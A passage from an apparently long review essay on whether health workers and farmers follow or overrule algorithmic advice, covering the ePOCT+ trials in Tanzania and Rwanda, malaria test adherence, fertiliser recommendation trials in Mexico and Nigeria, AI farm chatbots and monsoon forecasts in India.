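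The Rwandan counterpart was not randomized. In *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) divided 32 health centres into two groups with similar patient numbers and infrastructure. Nurses in one group used the tool from the start. Those in the other gave usual care for five months and then adopted it, so the researchers could compare the two groups and also compare the second group before and after it adopted the tool.

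| Usual care → ePOCT+ | Tanzania | Rwanda, between groups | Rwanda, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic prescribed, completed records only | 70.1% → 23.2% | 70.5% → 24.5% | 70.5% → 27.5% |
| Antibiotic prescribed, if every incomplete record hides one | 72.6% → 42.0% | 80.0% → 43.3% | 80.0% → 53.3% |
| Clinical failure by day 7, completed records only | 3.8% → 3.7% | 12.8% → 14.0% | 12.8% → 14.5% |
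| Visits completed with the tool | 76% | 75% | 64% |

The first row covers only visits in which the health worker completed the record on the tablet. A nurse who had already decided on an antibiotic could skip the tablet, so this row may overstate the effect. The second row counts every child without a completed record as having received an antibiotic. Even on that assumption, prescribing fell by about 27 to 37 percentage points. The Tanzanian figures in the second row are derived from the trial's counts.

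Health workers might also have under-reported the antibiotics they gave. To check, researchers sat in on 450 consultations in 18 of the Tanzanian facilities (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2024, *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*). They saw antibiotics prescribed in 37% of visits with the tool and 76% without it. The health workers' own records for the same days showed 31% and 68%. Both groups under-reported by a similar amount, so under-reporting does not explain the difference between them.

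### Were the children safe?

Clinical failure meant that a child was neither cured nor improved after a week, or had an unplanned hospital admission. In Tanzania, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups runs from 6 fewer failures per 1,000 children to 3 more. Since about 460 fewer children per 1,000 received an antibiotic, the great majority of the omitted prescriptions could not have affected recovery within a week. Nine children died in the ePOCT+ group and 11 in the comparison group.

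In Rwanda, deaths and hospital admissions without a referral were nearly twice as common in the group that started with the tool (0.66% against 0.36%). Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that this group had sicker children from the start, because they found no significant difference when the second group adopted the tool. But the estimated risk was also higher with the tool in that comparison (adjusted risk ratio 1.64, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 2.85), and there were too few events to rule out a real increase. In the randomized Tanzanian trial, which is the better guide, hospital admissions without a referral were about equally common in both groups.

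### Which advice nurses overruled

Staff most often departed from the advice by not using the tablet at all. In both countries, they often had to enter the same patient in a paper register too, and sometimes also in an electronic record. High staff turnover and patient numbers made this harder in the more remote Rwandan centres. Failure to use the tablet under these conditions is weak evidence about whether nurses trusted the tool.

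When Rwandan nurses did use the algorithm, they rejected about a quarter of the diagnoses it proposed. They rarely rejected an antibiotic it proposed, but about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were ones it had not proposed. The main paper on the Tanzanian trial gives no such counts.

These shares suggest that nurses overruled roughly 7% of the tablet's recommendations not to give an antibiotic. In the group that started with the tool, about 24 of every 100 children received an antibiotic. If each of them received only one, nurses added about 6 of the 24 and the tablet recommended the other 18. The tablet therefore recommended no antibiotic for about 82 children, and nurses overruled it for 6 of them. These nurses had been giving antibiotics to 70% of children, so following the tablet's advice this often was a large change of habit.

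When nurses overruled the tablet on treatment, they almost always gave more medicine. Clinicians in the Kenyan audit also seemed readier to add to a plan than to remove something from it. This imbalance may be smaller than it looks, though. If the tablet proposes medicines only for diagnoses the nurse has accepted, a nurse who doubts that a child has pneumonia can reject the diagnosis and never see the antibiotic, so the decision would not count as overruling treatment.

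Kulinkina and colleagues attribute the added antibiotics to old habits that more mentoring could change. Additions varied widely between clinicians and between health centres, which supports this view. But nobody re-examined the children, so in some cases the nurses may have correctly spotted an infection that the rules had missed.

### Answers that nobody had checked

The observers in Tanzania also recorded which assessments health workers made before entering their answers. Health workers had to answer questions on nearly all the major symptoms and signs before they could continue on the tablet, and they used it throughout the visit in 95% of the cases observed. Yet they asked about convulsions in only 33% of visits and about the child's ability to drink in 48%. They counted breaths for only 29% of the children who needed it. The tool accepted an estimated breathing rate, but many of the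 other answers must have been guesses or impressions.

A health worker's guess can be reasonable, since, as Tan and colleagues point out, a toddler who is smiling and playing is unlikely to have danger signs. The tool also improved some examinations. Health workers weighed 57% of children with it and 17% without it. Of 14 major symptoms and signs, they assessed 46% with the tool and 26% without it.

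The guesses matter because they make a health worker less able to catch wrong advice. Suppose a nurse enters a normal breathing rate without counting, and the child has pneumonia. The tablet suggests a common cold. Her own error caused the wrong advice, but it fits what she already thought, so she has little reason to doubt it and accepts it. *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers* (Karoui, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about Rwanda, where the quality of the advice depends on clinical skills that are often limited.

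This visit would even count as a success in the trial. Reviewers judged 82% of antibiotic decisions appropriate with the tool and 51% without it, but they compared each decision with the health worker's final diagnosis. By that standard, withholding an antibiotic for a "cold" is appropriate even if the child has pneumonia.

### When clinicians ignored negative malaria tests

Compliance with ePOCT+ is striking because earlier trials in the same country found little. In 2005, Reyburn, Mbakilwa and colleagues tested whether rapid malaria tests would stop clinicians giving malaria drugs to patients without malaria. They randomized 2,416 patients at three Tanzanian hospitals to a rapid test or to the usual microscopy of a blood slide (*Rapid diagnostic tests compared with malaria microscopy for guiding outpatient treatment*, 2007). A test result is not quite a recommendation, but national guidelines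 specified how to act on it, and the clinicians had just been trained on them.

| | Rapid test | Blood slide |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result, malaria drug prescribed | 186 of 188 (99%) | 171 of 174 (98%) |
| Negative result, malaria drug prescribed | 540 of 1,005 (54%) | 523 of 1,030 (51%) |

The clinicians had requested all these tests themselves. They acted on nearly all the positive results and ignored about half of the negative ones.

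Doubts about accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The hospitals' slides missed 29% of the infections that expert readers found, so clinicians had good reason to distrust them. The rapid tests missed only 5%, and the training had covered their accuracy, but clinicians ignored them just as often as the slides. This didn't change as the trial went on and clinicians gained experience with the tests.

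The comparison also bears on algorithm aversion because, as in the labelling experiments of Logg and colleagues, the same message came from different sources. Here, "no malaria" came from either a person at a microscope or a paper test strip. Clinicians discounted both about equally, which suggests that they objected to the message more than to its source. Children under five were an exception. Clinicians treated 64% of them for malaria after a negative rapid test and 54% after a negative slide.

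Reyburn and colleagues trace the habit to an older policy. When malaria drugs were cheap and plentiful, it seemed safer to treat several children without malaria than to miss one who had it. But this meant clinicians could overlook the real cause of a fever, such as a bacterial infection.

### Did clinicians spot the slides that were wrong?

The unreliable slides allow an estimate of how clinicians responded to wrong results, which the ePOCT+ trials can't show. Expert readers found malaria parasites in 39 patients whose hospital slides were negative. A clinician who treated one of these patients for malaria was right to ignore the result.

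The paper does not report how many of the 39 received treatment, but its totals for correct prescriptions imply about 20. Clinicians therefore followed about half of the wrong negative results. They also followed about half of the right ones, so their selectivity was close to zero.

That estimate may understate how well clinicians identified missed infections, because the three hospitals differed greatly. Of the 269 patients in the trial who received a malaria drug and had parasites, 249 were at the hospital where malaria was most common, so most of the 39 missed infections were probably there too. Clinicians at that hospital treated only 27% of patients with negative slides. If they treated half of the patients with missed infections, they were identifying those patients better than chance. As with the Nigerian recommendations, pooling the data can hide some of clinicians' ability to filter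 out errors. However, the numbers are small, and some people carry malaria parasites without being ill from them.

### Workshops and text messages

A few years later, a trial in the same part of Tanzania showed that clinicians' response to negative tests could change. Cundill, Mbakilwa and colleagues (*Prescriber and patient-oriented behavioural interventions*, 2015) randomized 36 primary care facilities to three groups. All the facilities received rapid tests and the government's two-day training. In two of the groups, health workers also attended three small workshops and later received text messages. One of these two groups also had leaflets and posters for patients.

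| | Standard training | With workshops and texts | With workshops, texts and patient materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative test, malaria drug prescribed | 19% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive test, recommended malaria drug prescribed | 80% | 83% | 77% |
| Negative test, antibiotic prescribed | 74% | 78% | 75% |

After adjustment, each of the fuller packages reduced the share of patients given malaria drugs after a negative test by about 10 percentage points. Health workers did not become less likely to treat patients who tested positive.

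Even with standard training, the rate was 19%, far below the 54% in Reyburn's trial. The settings differed, and in 2010 the World Health Organization had stopped recommending malaria drugs for every child with an unexplained fever and told health workers to test first wherever possible. Malaria was also becoming rarer in the area.

In interviews for *The development of effective behaviour change interventions*, health workers described a negative test as a possible source of conflict with patients, and some avoided the conflict by giving malaria drugs anyway. Lectures on accuracy had missed this problem, so the workshops had health workers use role-play to practise explaining a negative result to someone who disagreed with it. According to *Bringing the state into the clinic?*, health workers also received research papers on the tests, and trainers encouraged them to withhold malaria drugs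 after negative tests and see what happened. Seeing patients recover without the drugs gives health workers evidence that the test is right, which is a better basis for trust than encouragement alone.

Health workers first received text messages showing how many of their patients with negative tests had been given a malaria drug in the previous month. Later messages added advice and motivational proverbs. Among all patients without malaria, the share wrongly prescribed the recommended malaria drugs fell from 4% after the workshops to 2% and then 1% as the messages arrived, while the rate under standard training stayed between 7% and 9%. The leaflets and posters had little further effect on malaria drug prescribing. Patients' expectations may therefore influence prescribing mostly through what health workers believe patients expect and how confident they feel in saying no.

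A second test may also help, because health workers who doubt one result may accept two that agree. In Blantyre, Malawi, health workers at clinics without a microscope gave malaria drugs to 58% of patients with a negative rapid test, according to *Comparative field performance and adherence to test results*. At clinics that also used microscopy, they gave the drugs to 7% of patients when both tests were negative. The clinics were not randomized and may have differed in other ways.

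Shortages also limited what health workers could do. About half of the Tanzanian facilities ran out of rapid tests at some point, and a similar share ran out of the main malaria drug. The first drug shortage typically lasted 41 days. Some patients who tested positive may have left without the recommended drug because the facility had none.

Antibiotic prescribing rose in all three groups, from 62–67% of consultations before the trial to 70–75%. A negative malaria test rules out one cause of a fever but doesn't identify another, and many health workers still wanted to prescribe something. ePOCT+ added a CRP test and an alternative diagnosis, and it reduced antibiotic prescribing without an increase in other medicines.

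### High use, little change

Health workers who use a tool don't necessarily change what they prescribe. Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues (2025) report the TIMCI trial in *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*. The trial covered 157,677 children under five at 172 facilities in India and Tanzania. All the facilities outside the control group received oxygen monitors, and 24 in Tanzania also received a tablet algorithm. Health workers used the algorithm for 75% of children, almost the same share as in the DYNAMIC trial in Tanzania. Yet antibiotic prescribing did not fall significantly from the control group's level of about 74% of children aged 2 to 59 months.

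A national programme in Burkina Faso shows a similar gap: health workers used its tablet in 92% of children's consultations, but antibiotic use fell by only about 6% to 15%, according to *Predicting malaria epidemics in Burkina Faso with machine learning*. The tablet requires a malaria test and then lists every diagnosis to consider. *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI* (Sarrassat, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the programme in a trial that introduced the tool to districts in stages.

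One likely reason for the difference is the rules themselves, since a health worker who perfectly follows an algorithm that recommends many antibiotics will prescribe many. Keitel, Kagoro and colleagues (2017) tested this more directly in *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* by randomizing 3,739 feverish children in Dar es Salaam to one of two tablet algorithms. One followed IMCI, and the other was an early version of ePOCT+ with CRP and other tests. Health workers prescribed antibiotics to 30% of children in the IMCI group and 11% in the ePOCT+ group, which also had 43% fewer clinical failures. Since both groups used a tablet, the differences came from the rules and the tests.

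Mentoring is another likely reason. In the DYNAMIC trials, the research team visited Tanzanian clinics every two or three months and contacted staff several times a month. Dashboards in both countries compared each clinic's antibiotic prescribing with that of others. Health workers received the tool, mentoring and dashboards together, so the trials can't show how much each contributed. TIMCI also included supervision and measured prescribing differently, so comparing it with DYNAMIC can't separate these effects either.

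In the observed visits, health workers seem to have improved most at what the mentors monitored. Tan and colleagues write that mentoring and dashboards focused more on antibiotics and use of the tool than on examining the child. Antibiotic prescribing halved, but health workers still did not check most danger signs, and advice to parents hardly changed.

Prompts from an algorithm can also help health workers act on a measurement. In TIMCI, the guidelines called for urgent referral of any child with a blood oxygen level below 90%. Among Tanzanian children aged 2 to 59 months with such a reading, health workers referred 16 of 91 (18%) when they had only the monitor and 46 of 93 (49%) when they also had the algorithm. Parents reported that only 9 of those 46 children reached a hospital, and the researchers found no record of any receiving oxygen there. Travel and hospital costs often prevent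 parents from following a referral, and health workers who know this may see little point in referring a child.

### Why compliance doesn't test judgement

The fall in antibiotic prescribing shows that health workers will follow a tablet's advice even when it goes against a strong habit, but not whether they would notice if that advice were wrong.

In Rwanda, the tablet proposed no antibiotic for about 82 of every 100 children, and nurses gave one to about 6 of those 82. If the advice was wrong for 5 of the 82, the nurses' additions might have included all five, which would be excellent judgement, or none of them, in which case five children missed a drug they needed and six received one they didn't need. About 24 of the 100 children would have received an antibiotic in either case, so the prescribing rate doesn't show how well the nurses judged.

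Recovery rates are too coarse to distinguish the two cases. Even under usual care, more than one in eight Rwandan children had not recovered after a week, and some children with a missed infection recover anyway. To measure over-reliance, a study would need independent judgements of each recommendation, as in the Nigerian trial, or practice cases with planted errors, as in Lahore.

Like Penda's rankings, the dashboards could make the problem worse, because a nurse who correctly adds an antibiotic still raises her clinic's prescribing rate. The text messages about malaria drugs had the same weakness, but it mattered less because the rapid tests were seldom wrong.

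TIMCI contains one possible sign of over-reliance. Among children aged 2 to 59 months, deaths and delayed or unreferred hospital admissions were slightly more common where health workers had only the oxygen monitor (0.3%) than in the control group (0.1%). Beynon and colleagues suggest that a normal oxygen reading may have falsely reassured some health workers about children who had other signs of severe illness. They also offer other explanations, such as that some children received a first dose before referral but never reached the hospital for the rest of their treatment. Nobody observed the consultations or re-examined the children, so the trial can't show which explanation is right.

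## Mexico and Nigeria: personalised fertiliser recommendations for farmers

Farmers who follow wrong advice risk their own harvest, so they have more reason than health workers to question it. They also have to buy the recommended inputs, so some trials of fertiliser advice gave one group money or fertiliser as well, which helps show how much of the refusal to follow the advice was due to lack of cash. None of these trials established whether the advice was right for each field.

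### From soil sample to recommendation

Fertiliser mainly supplies nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. A typical decision aid estimates how much of each a crop needs, subtracts what the soil already holds, and converts the shortfall into bags of fertiliser. Corral, Giné and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption*, describe such a model, which they used in a trial with maize farmers in Mexico. It assumes that the scarcest nutrient limits the harvest:

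yield = the smallest of *N*/*n*, *P*/*p* and *K*/*k*

*N*, *P* and *K* are the kilograms of each nutrient available per hectare, and *n*, *p* and *k* are the kilograms that a tonne of maize needs. Extra nitrogen therefore doesn't raise the yield of a field that lacks potassium.

Suppose a tonne of maize needs 25 kg of nitrogen and the target is 4.5 tonnes per hectare. The crop needs about 112 kg. If the soil supplies 42 kg, the field is 70 kg short, and since urea is 46% nitrogen, the model recommends about 152 kg of urea. (The soil figures are invented.)

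Each step can go wrong. A soil sample may not represent the whole field, and a dry season may leave the crop unable to use the fertiliser. The target yield is also partly a matter of choice. Ideally it would be the yield that maximises profit, but this model treats yield as roughly proportional to nutrients, so it cannot be used to show when another bag of fertiliser would cost more than the extra crop is worth. The researchers chose 4.5 tonnes because the fertiliser for it would cost about what farmers already spent.

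Prices also affect whether fertiliser is worth buying. If a $40 bag adds 200 kg of maize, the farmer gains $10 when maize sells for 25 cents a kilogram and loses $10 when it sells for 15 cents. Farmers must buy the fertiliser months before they know the price. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes seaweed farmers in Bali who kept to their usual methods because an NGO's recommendations would have raised their yields but lowered their profits. A trial that measured only adoption would have counted their sound decision as a failure to follow advice.

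### The Mexican trial

Corral and colleagues tested the soil of every participating farm in 13 municipalities of Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico. Farmers used 77% more urea than the model recommended, but only 28% of the recommended potassium chloride. The researchers then randomized farmers individually to five groups and followed 678 of them from 2014 to 2017.

Four groups received a soil report, recommendations and free help from a respected local extension company, which held three group meetings and offered three field visits. Three of the four also received a grant of 2,000 pesos (about $150) to spend at a partner dealer. Two of these could spend it only on recommended inputs, including rental of a precision drill that places seed and fertiliser together, while the third could spend it on anything the dealer sold. The control group received nothing until 2016, when it got the recommendations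 without the extension help.

| Advice based on | Grant | Bought first fertiliser package, 2015 | Yield compared with control, 2015 | Extra new practices compared with control, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's own plot | Recommended inputs only | 81% | +17% | 0.46 |
| Local average | Recommended inputs only | 90% | +12% | 0.33 |
| Local average | Any input | 97% | +15% | 0.78 |
| Local average | None | 7% | +9% (not significant) | 0.24 |

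The last column counts six practices that were rare before the trial, such as sowing with the precision drill or using hybrid seed.

Farmers who received advice without a grant adopted slightly more new practices than the control group, but their fertiliser use did not change. The gap between the urea farmers applied and the recommended amount shrank by 71% with the restricted grant and averaged advice, and by a similar amount when farmers could spend the grant freely.

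Control farmers harvested 2.36 tonnes per hectare, and even the groups with grants harvested less than 2.8, far below the target of 4.5. The model had assumed normal rain, but 73% of farmers reported a drought that year. Farmers could not tell from the harvest whether the problem was bad advice or bad weather. Profits did not clearly rise in any group.

### Money or mistrust?

The jump from 7% to 90% or more shows that distrust of the advice was not enough to stop most farmers from trying it. Farmers without a grant had the same kind of report and the same extension company. Farmers with the unrestricted grant could have spent it all on their usual urea, but nearly all bought the recommended package.

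Corral and colleagues summarise an earlier trial in Bihar, India, which found that soil tests and recommendations had no effect on fertiliser use. The Bihar researchers suspected that farmers had not understood the advice, had not trusted it or could not afford it. The Mexican team put much effort into explaining the reports and worked with a company that farmers respected, but only 7% bought the package without a grant.

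The recommended fertiliser cost about as much as farmers already spent, so lack of cash explains less than it seems to. Farmers may still have been short of money at sowing, when the first package was due, as they usually first applied fertiliser about 36 days later. The dealer was also 17 km away on average and stocked a brand they did not know.

The grant also made it cheaper to be wrong. Suppose a farmer believes that the advice is right with probability *p*. It makes sense to follow it if:

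*p* × gain if right > (1 − *p*) × loss if wrong

Suppose a farmer is 60% confident that a recommendation will work, and expects to gain 1,000 pesos if it does and lose 2,000 if it doesn't. The farmer should refuse it, because the expected gain (600 pesos) is less than the expected loss (800 pesos). If a grant cuts the possible loss to 500 pesos, the expected loss falls to 200 pesos and the farmer should accept, even with the same level of trust. In this example, the farmer refuses because of doubt and financial risk together, and removing either would reverse the decision.

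Corral and colleagues acknowledge that farmers may also have read the grant as a sign that the researchers believed in their own advice. The trial cannot separate these effects. A loan would have eased the shortage of cash but left farmers with the loss if the advice failed. Insurance would have covered that loss without easing the shortage. Randomly assigning farmers to loans or insurance could show whether the shortage of cash or the risk of loss mattered more.

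### Did farmers notice advice that did not fit?

Averaged advice was bound to be wrong for many plots. Corral and colleagues give the example of two neighbours, one whose plot lacks 20 kg of phosphorus and one whose plot has 20 kg too much. The average shortfall is zero, so neither receives advice to add any. Such cases were probably common, since most of the variation in soil nutrients was between plots in the same locality. Differences between localities explained only 11% of the variation in nitrogen and about 20% for phosphorus and potassium.

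In the unrestricted-grant group, 97% of farmers bought the package, so they could have rejected little of the wrong advice. If the advice was wrong for half of 100 farmers, and all three who refused it were in that half, farmers would have accepted 100% of the right advice and 94% of the wrong advice, a selectivity of 6 points at most. But farmers who bought the package could still change the dose, and those in the grant groups did not match the recommended amounts exactly. Some of the differences may have been sensible corrections. The researchers measured adherence by how close farmers came to the recommended dose, so any correction lowered measured adherence. Because they had tested every plot, their data could show whether farmers given averaged advice adjusted their doses towards what their own soil needed.

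Advice based on the farmer's own plot should have been more accurate, but fewer farmers followed it. One reason is cost, since plot-specific packages contained more fertiliser and farmers had to add about 700 pesos of their own to buy the second package, compared with 400 for the averaged version. Cost cannot be the whole explanation, because the grant normally covered the first package in both groups, and farmers with plot-specific advice were also less often present for the free field visits.

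Other trials also found little benefit from tailoring. In *Impacts of personalized picture-based crop advisories* (2024), Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer report that advice based on pictures of farmers' own crops in India and Kenya did not significantly improve on generic advice. These results do not support the hope that farmers will follow advice more readily because it fits their field. However, they do not show that farmers can't recognise better advice, since no farmer saw both versions and the tailored version may have been only slightly better.

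### What happened when the grants ended

In 2015, farmers with grants used two to three more of the new practices than the control group. By 2017, two seasons after the support ended, the difference had fallen to 0.33 practices for farmers who had received averaged advice with the restricted grant, and to 0.78 for those who could spend freely. Letting farmers ignore the advice did not reduce adherence at first, and it more than doubled the increase that remained in 2017.

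Farmers with the unrestricted grant reported more trust in the extension company and the dealer, and in 2016 they were 14 percentage points more likely than those with the restricted grant to say they would follow the recommendations the next season. They had also attended slightly more of the group meetings. Corral and colleagues suggest that having to choose made these farmers pay more attention. *Autonomy and Technology Adoption* (Bushong, Corral and colleagues, 2020), a revised version of the same paper, adds a laboratory experiment with different participants that reproduced the main results. Its tests were consistent with memory explaining the whole effect of choice on persistence.

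This is encouraging for tools that leave the decision to the user, but it concerns only willingness to follow advice. Nobody checked whether the farmers who had chosen freely kept the practices that suited their land and dropped the others. The first season brought no clear rise in profit, so a farmer who stopped using the recommended mix after a dry year might have been giving up too soon or responding sensibly to poor returns.

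### Two apps in northern Nigeria

RiceAdvice, an Android app from the research centre AfricaRice, handles the farmer's budget differently. According to AfricaRice's *RiceAdvice*, farmers provide details of their field, usual yield and water supply, the cost of the fertilisers they can get, and the market price of rice. They can also choose a target yield they can afford, as AfricaRice's *RiceVideos* explains. This removes one reason for refusing advice, since the recommendations can fit the farmer's budget.

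*One size fits all?* (Arouna, Michler and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of personalised fertiliser advice in Kano, Nigeria. Households that received only the advice raised their yields by 7% and their profits by 10%, without using more fertiliser overall. Households that also received the recommended fertiliser raised their yields by 20% and their profits by 23%.

The first result shows that a shortage of cash did not stop households from following at least some of the advice, because they could use a similar amount of fertiliser differently. In Mexico, following the advice also cost no more than usual, but it required a new dealer, a new brand and earlier payment. The households given free fertiliser may have gained more because they followed the advice more closely, or simply because they had more fertiliser to apply. The yields and profits also do not show how many households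 followed the advice.

Another Nigerian trial, by Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues, examined risk. Over three years, it evaluated Nutrient Expert, a tool that extension agents use to generate fertiliser recommendations for an individual maize field, with 792 maize-growing households. CIMMYT's *Nutrient Management* describes how researchers adapted the tool to Nigeria, partly through test plots that showed how maize grew when the soil lacked particular nutrients. One group of households received only the recommendations, while another also received information on how much maize prices vary and what that meant for the return on fertiliser. VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* notes that extension advice rarely includes such information, although maize prices swing widely between seasons.

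The recommendations alone improved how farmers applied fertiliser and raised yields, but did not necessarily lead them to use more of it. Farmers who also learned about the variation in returns invested slightly more, and the increase lasted beyond the first year. Learning about the risk may have reassured farmers who had imagined worse odds, or the advice may have seemed more credible because it came with a warning that the investment might not pay off. The effect suggests that some farmers had held back for lack of information. Because farmers still bore the risk themselves, the trial cannot show how many would have invested if somebody had covered their losses.

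### How much farmers respond to advice alone

The Mexican and Nigerian programmes were intensive, with soil tests, field visits or a long list of questions. Text messages are much cheaper and reach far more people. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with 128,000 farmers in East Africa. The messages multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.29). An increase of that size would raise the share of farmers who follow a recommendation from 10% to about 12%, or from 30% to about 34%.

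Repeating the messages helped, but more detailed local information, different wording and extra phone calls did not. Fabregas and colleagues also found little sign of message fatigue, in contrast to the alert fatigue that worried Penda's designers in Kenya, perhaps because an occasional text interrupts less than a warning during a consultation. The effect faded over time, but texts cost so little that they can still be worth sending.

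Small responses like these are poor evidence of algorithm aversion, since many farmers may not have read the message or may already have been doing what it recommended. Advice can still be valuable when the average response is small. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) randomized access to a phone-based advisory service among 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha, India. Yields rose modestly, but farmers with access were much less likely to lose their crop, and the benefit was concentrated in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather.

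### AI chat advisers

Newer services let farmers ask an LLM their own questions. One of the largest, Farmer.Chat, comes from the non-profit Digital Green and accepts text, voice messages and photographs. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that it reaches 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries. Randomized evidence on its effects is not yet available.

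*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is a registered trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, due to end in March 2027. Half the villages get help installing and using the app. Half of each group also sees a video of a local farmer, meant to encourage new ideas. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the team added sessions in some villages in April 2026 for users to share their experiences. These might help farmers spot bad advice, since a neighbour may already have tried it.

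A second trial, which runs until January 2028, covers 317 villages and about 2,600 farming households in Ethiopia. AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes three groups of villages. In the first, extension agents learn to use the app. In the second, they also encourage farmers to use it themselves. The third is a control. Comparing the first two will show what direct access adds to access through an agent, who could in principle catch mistakes before they reach the farmer.

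Neither registration lists acceptance of wrong advice as an outcome. The trials will measure use, knowledge and adoption of good practices, and later production or income. None of the completed fertiliser trials measured acceptance of wrong advice either, so randomized trials have hardly studied over-reliance among farmers.

For the *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), the survey firm 60 Decibels interviewed 450 Kenyan users of the app and matched its answers to each farmer's last three questions with what the farmer reported doing about them. If agronomists also rated each answer, the same data would give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many farmers would have done the same thing without the app, and farmers may misremember or exaggerate what they did.

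For now, the evidence of over-reliance is anecdotal. TechSpot's *Farmer trusted AI after it gave good advice* (2026) reports that a 67-year-old farmer in China lost 25 acres of crops after following advice on mixing herbicides from a chatbot whose earlier advice had been good. The radiologists who trusted a tool after ten correct suggestions made a similar mistake, but one news story cannot show how common this is among farmers.

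### Trust in a machine and trust in an extension officer

Surveys of farmers' trust in AI have produced different results, partly because they sampled different people. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, report high satisfaction in a study of 800 farmers that covered pilot services in Kenya and Bihar. *Understanding Farmer Information Ecosystems in Kenya* (2025) found that trust in AI advice was low and that many farmers preferred extension officers or local radio. It also found that the AI's content was technically sound but did not fully fit farmers' circumstances, so some of the reluctance may be a reasonable response to the advice.

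A labelling experiment like that of Logg and colleagues, with an app and an officer as the two sources, could isolate algorithm aversion among farmers. *Does trust in the extension source improve learning outcomes?* reports a related experiment in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe, which randomly assigned farmers to training by public extension agents, private agents or fellow farmers and measured their trust in each. Farmers trusted the public agents most, and test scores rose by 9 percentage points with those agents, compared with 7 for the training overall. The experiment cannot show whether farmers would discount advice from a machine, because all the trainers were human and the test measured learning.

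Some designers hope that farmers will trust automated advice more if an extension officer has checked it. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian service in which an LLM drafts the advice and an officer checks it. In a survey of 36 farmers, respondents strongly agreed that knowing about the check increased their trust. The paper treats this as proof that purely automated advice lacks credibility, but a small group of users answering a direct question is too little evidence for that conclusion. Greater trust could also make over-reliance worse. A farmer who knows that an officer has approved a herbicide dose has less reason to question it, so the farmer's safety depends on whether the officer really checked.

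## India: monsoon forecasts and what farmers did with them

Farmers can't test a monsoon forecast on a few rows first, as they can with a fertiliser recommendation they doubt, because they have to buy seed and plant before the rains show whether the forecast was right. But forecasts make reliance easier to study, because researchers can use their past accuracy to calculate how much a farmer should trust the next one.

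### Why the date of the first rains matters

The southern Indian state of Telangana gets about 80% of its annual rain during the monsoon. The rains arrive in early to mid-June on average, but the arrival date had a standard deviation of about 20 days between 1979 and 2019. Farmers have to decide beforehand how much land to prepare, what to grow and how much to spend. A late monsoon shortens the growing season, so a farmer who wrongly expects an early one spends too much. According to J-PAL, a farmer who wrongly expects late rains plants too little and misses the benefit of a long season.

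*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) uses Indian district records to estimate that a three-week delay in the monsoon lowers rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%, even if total rainfall is the same. Farmers who expect an early monsoon therefore have reason to plant more land, and more cotton in particular.

The India Meteorological Department (IMD) predicts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is almost unrelated to the date elsewhere. Burlig and colleagues instead tested a forecast for Telangana itself, available about 40 days ahead, from the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre. *The value of forecasts* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the institute's model gives a probability for each possible date. The researchers summarise these probabilities as a range of likely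 dates, which in 2022 was 11 to 19 June. A monsoon arriving on 25 June would have been unlikely but possible, so it would not have proved the model bad.

### How far a farmer should move

Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 30% chance of a good season, and then a forecast that is right 74% of the time predicts a good one. In 100 seasons, 30 would be good and 70 bad. The forecast would correctly predict a good season in about 22 of the 30, and wrongly predict one in about 18 of the 70. About 22 of the 40 predictions of a good season would be right, so the farmer should raise the estimate from 30% to 55%.

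With a prior belief *p* and a forecast of accuracy *q*, the same for good and bad seasons, Bayes' rule gives:

belief after a "good" forecast = *p* × *q* / (*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*))

| Belief before the forecast | Forecast right 50% of the time | Right 74% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 55% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 97% |

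A farmer trusts the 74% accurate forecast too much if they jump from 30% to certainty, and too little if they stay at 30%. If planting extra cotton gains as much in a good season as it loses in a bad one, moving to 55% is enough to make planting worthwhile.

This benchmark measures the farmer's reasoning against what was known before the season. A farmer who revises the chance that cotton will be profitable to 55%, and plants it, will still lose money in 45% of such seasons. Judging by outcomes would classify each of those losses as over-reliance, even though the farmer made no mistake.

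### What Telangana's farmers believed

Burlig and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups. Farmers in 100 villages could get the forecast, those in 50 could get insurance against a late monsoon, and the other 100 were the control group. The trial included 5 to 10 farmers per village, about 1,240 in all. ICRISAT, a crop research institute that farmers in the area know well, helped deliver the forecast. Surveyors told farmers the forecast had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten. They offered it for sale at prices low enough that more than 85% of farmers took it.

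The surveyors asked farmers to show when they expected the monsoon by spreading ten beans over the two-week periods of the local calendar. They asked once before the forecast and again about two weeks later. The monsoon then arrived when the forecast had predicted. In the control group, farmers' second estimates were off by about ten days on average. The forecast reduced this error by 26%, or about two and a half days (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 49%).

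Bayes' rule also gives a benchmark for dates. If errors follow a bell curve, a farmer should move this fraction of the way towards the forecast:

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

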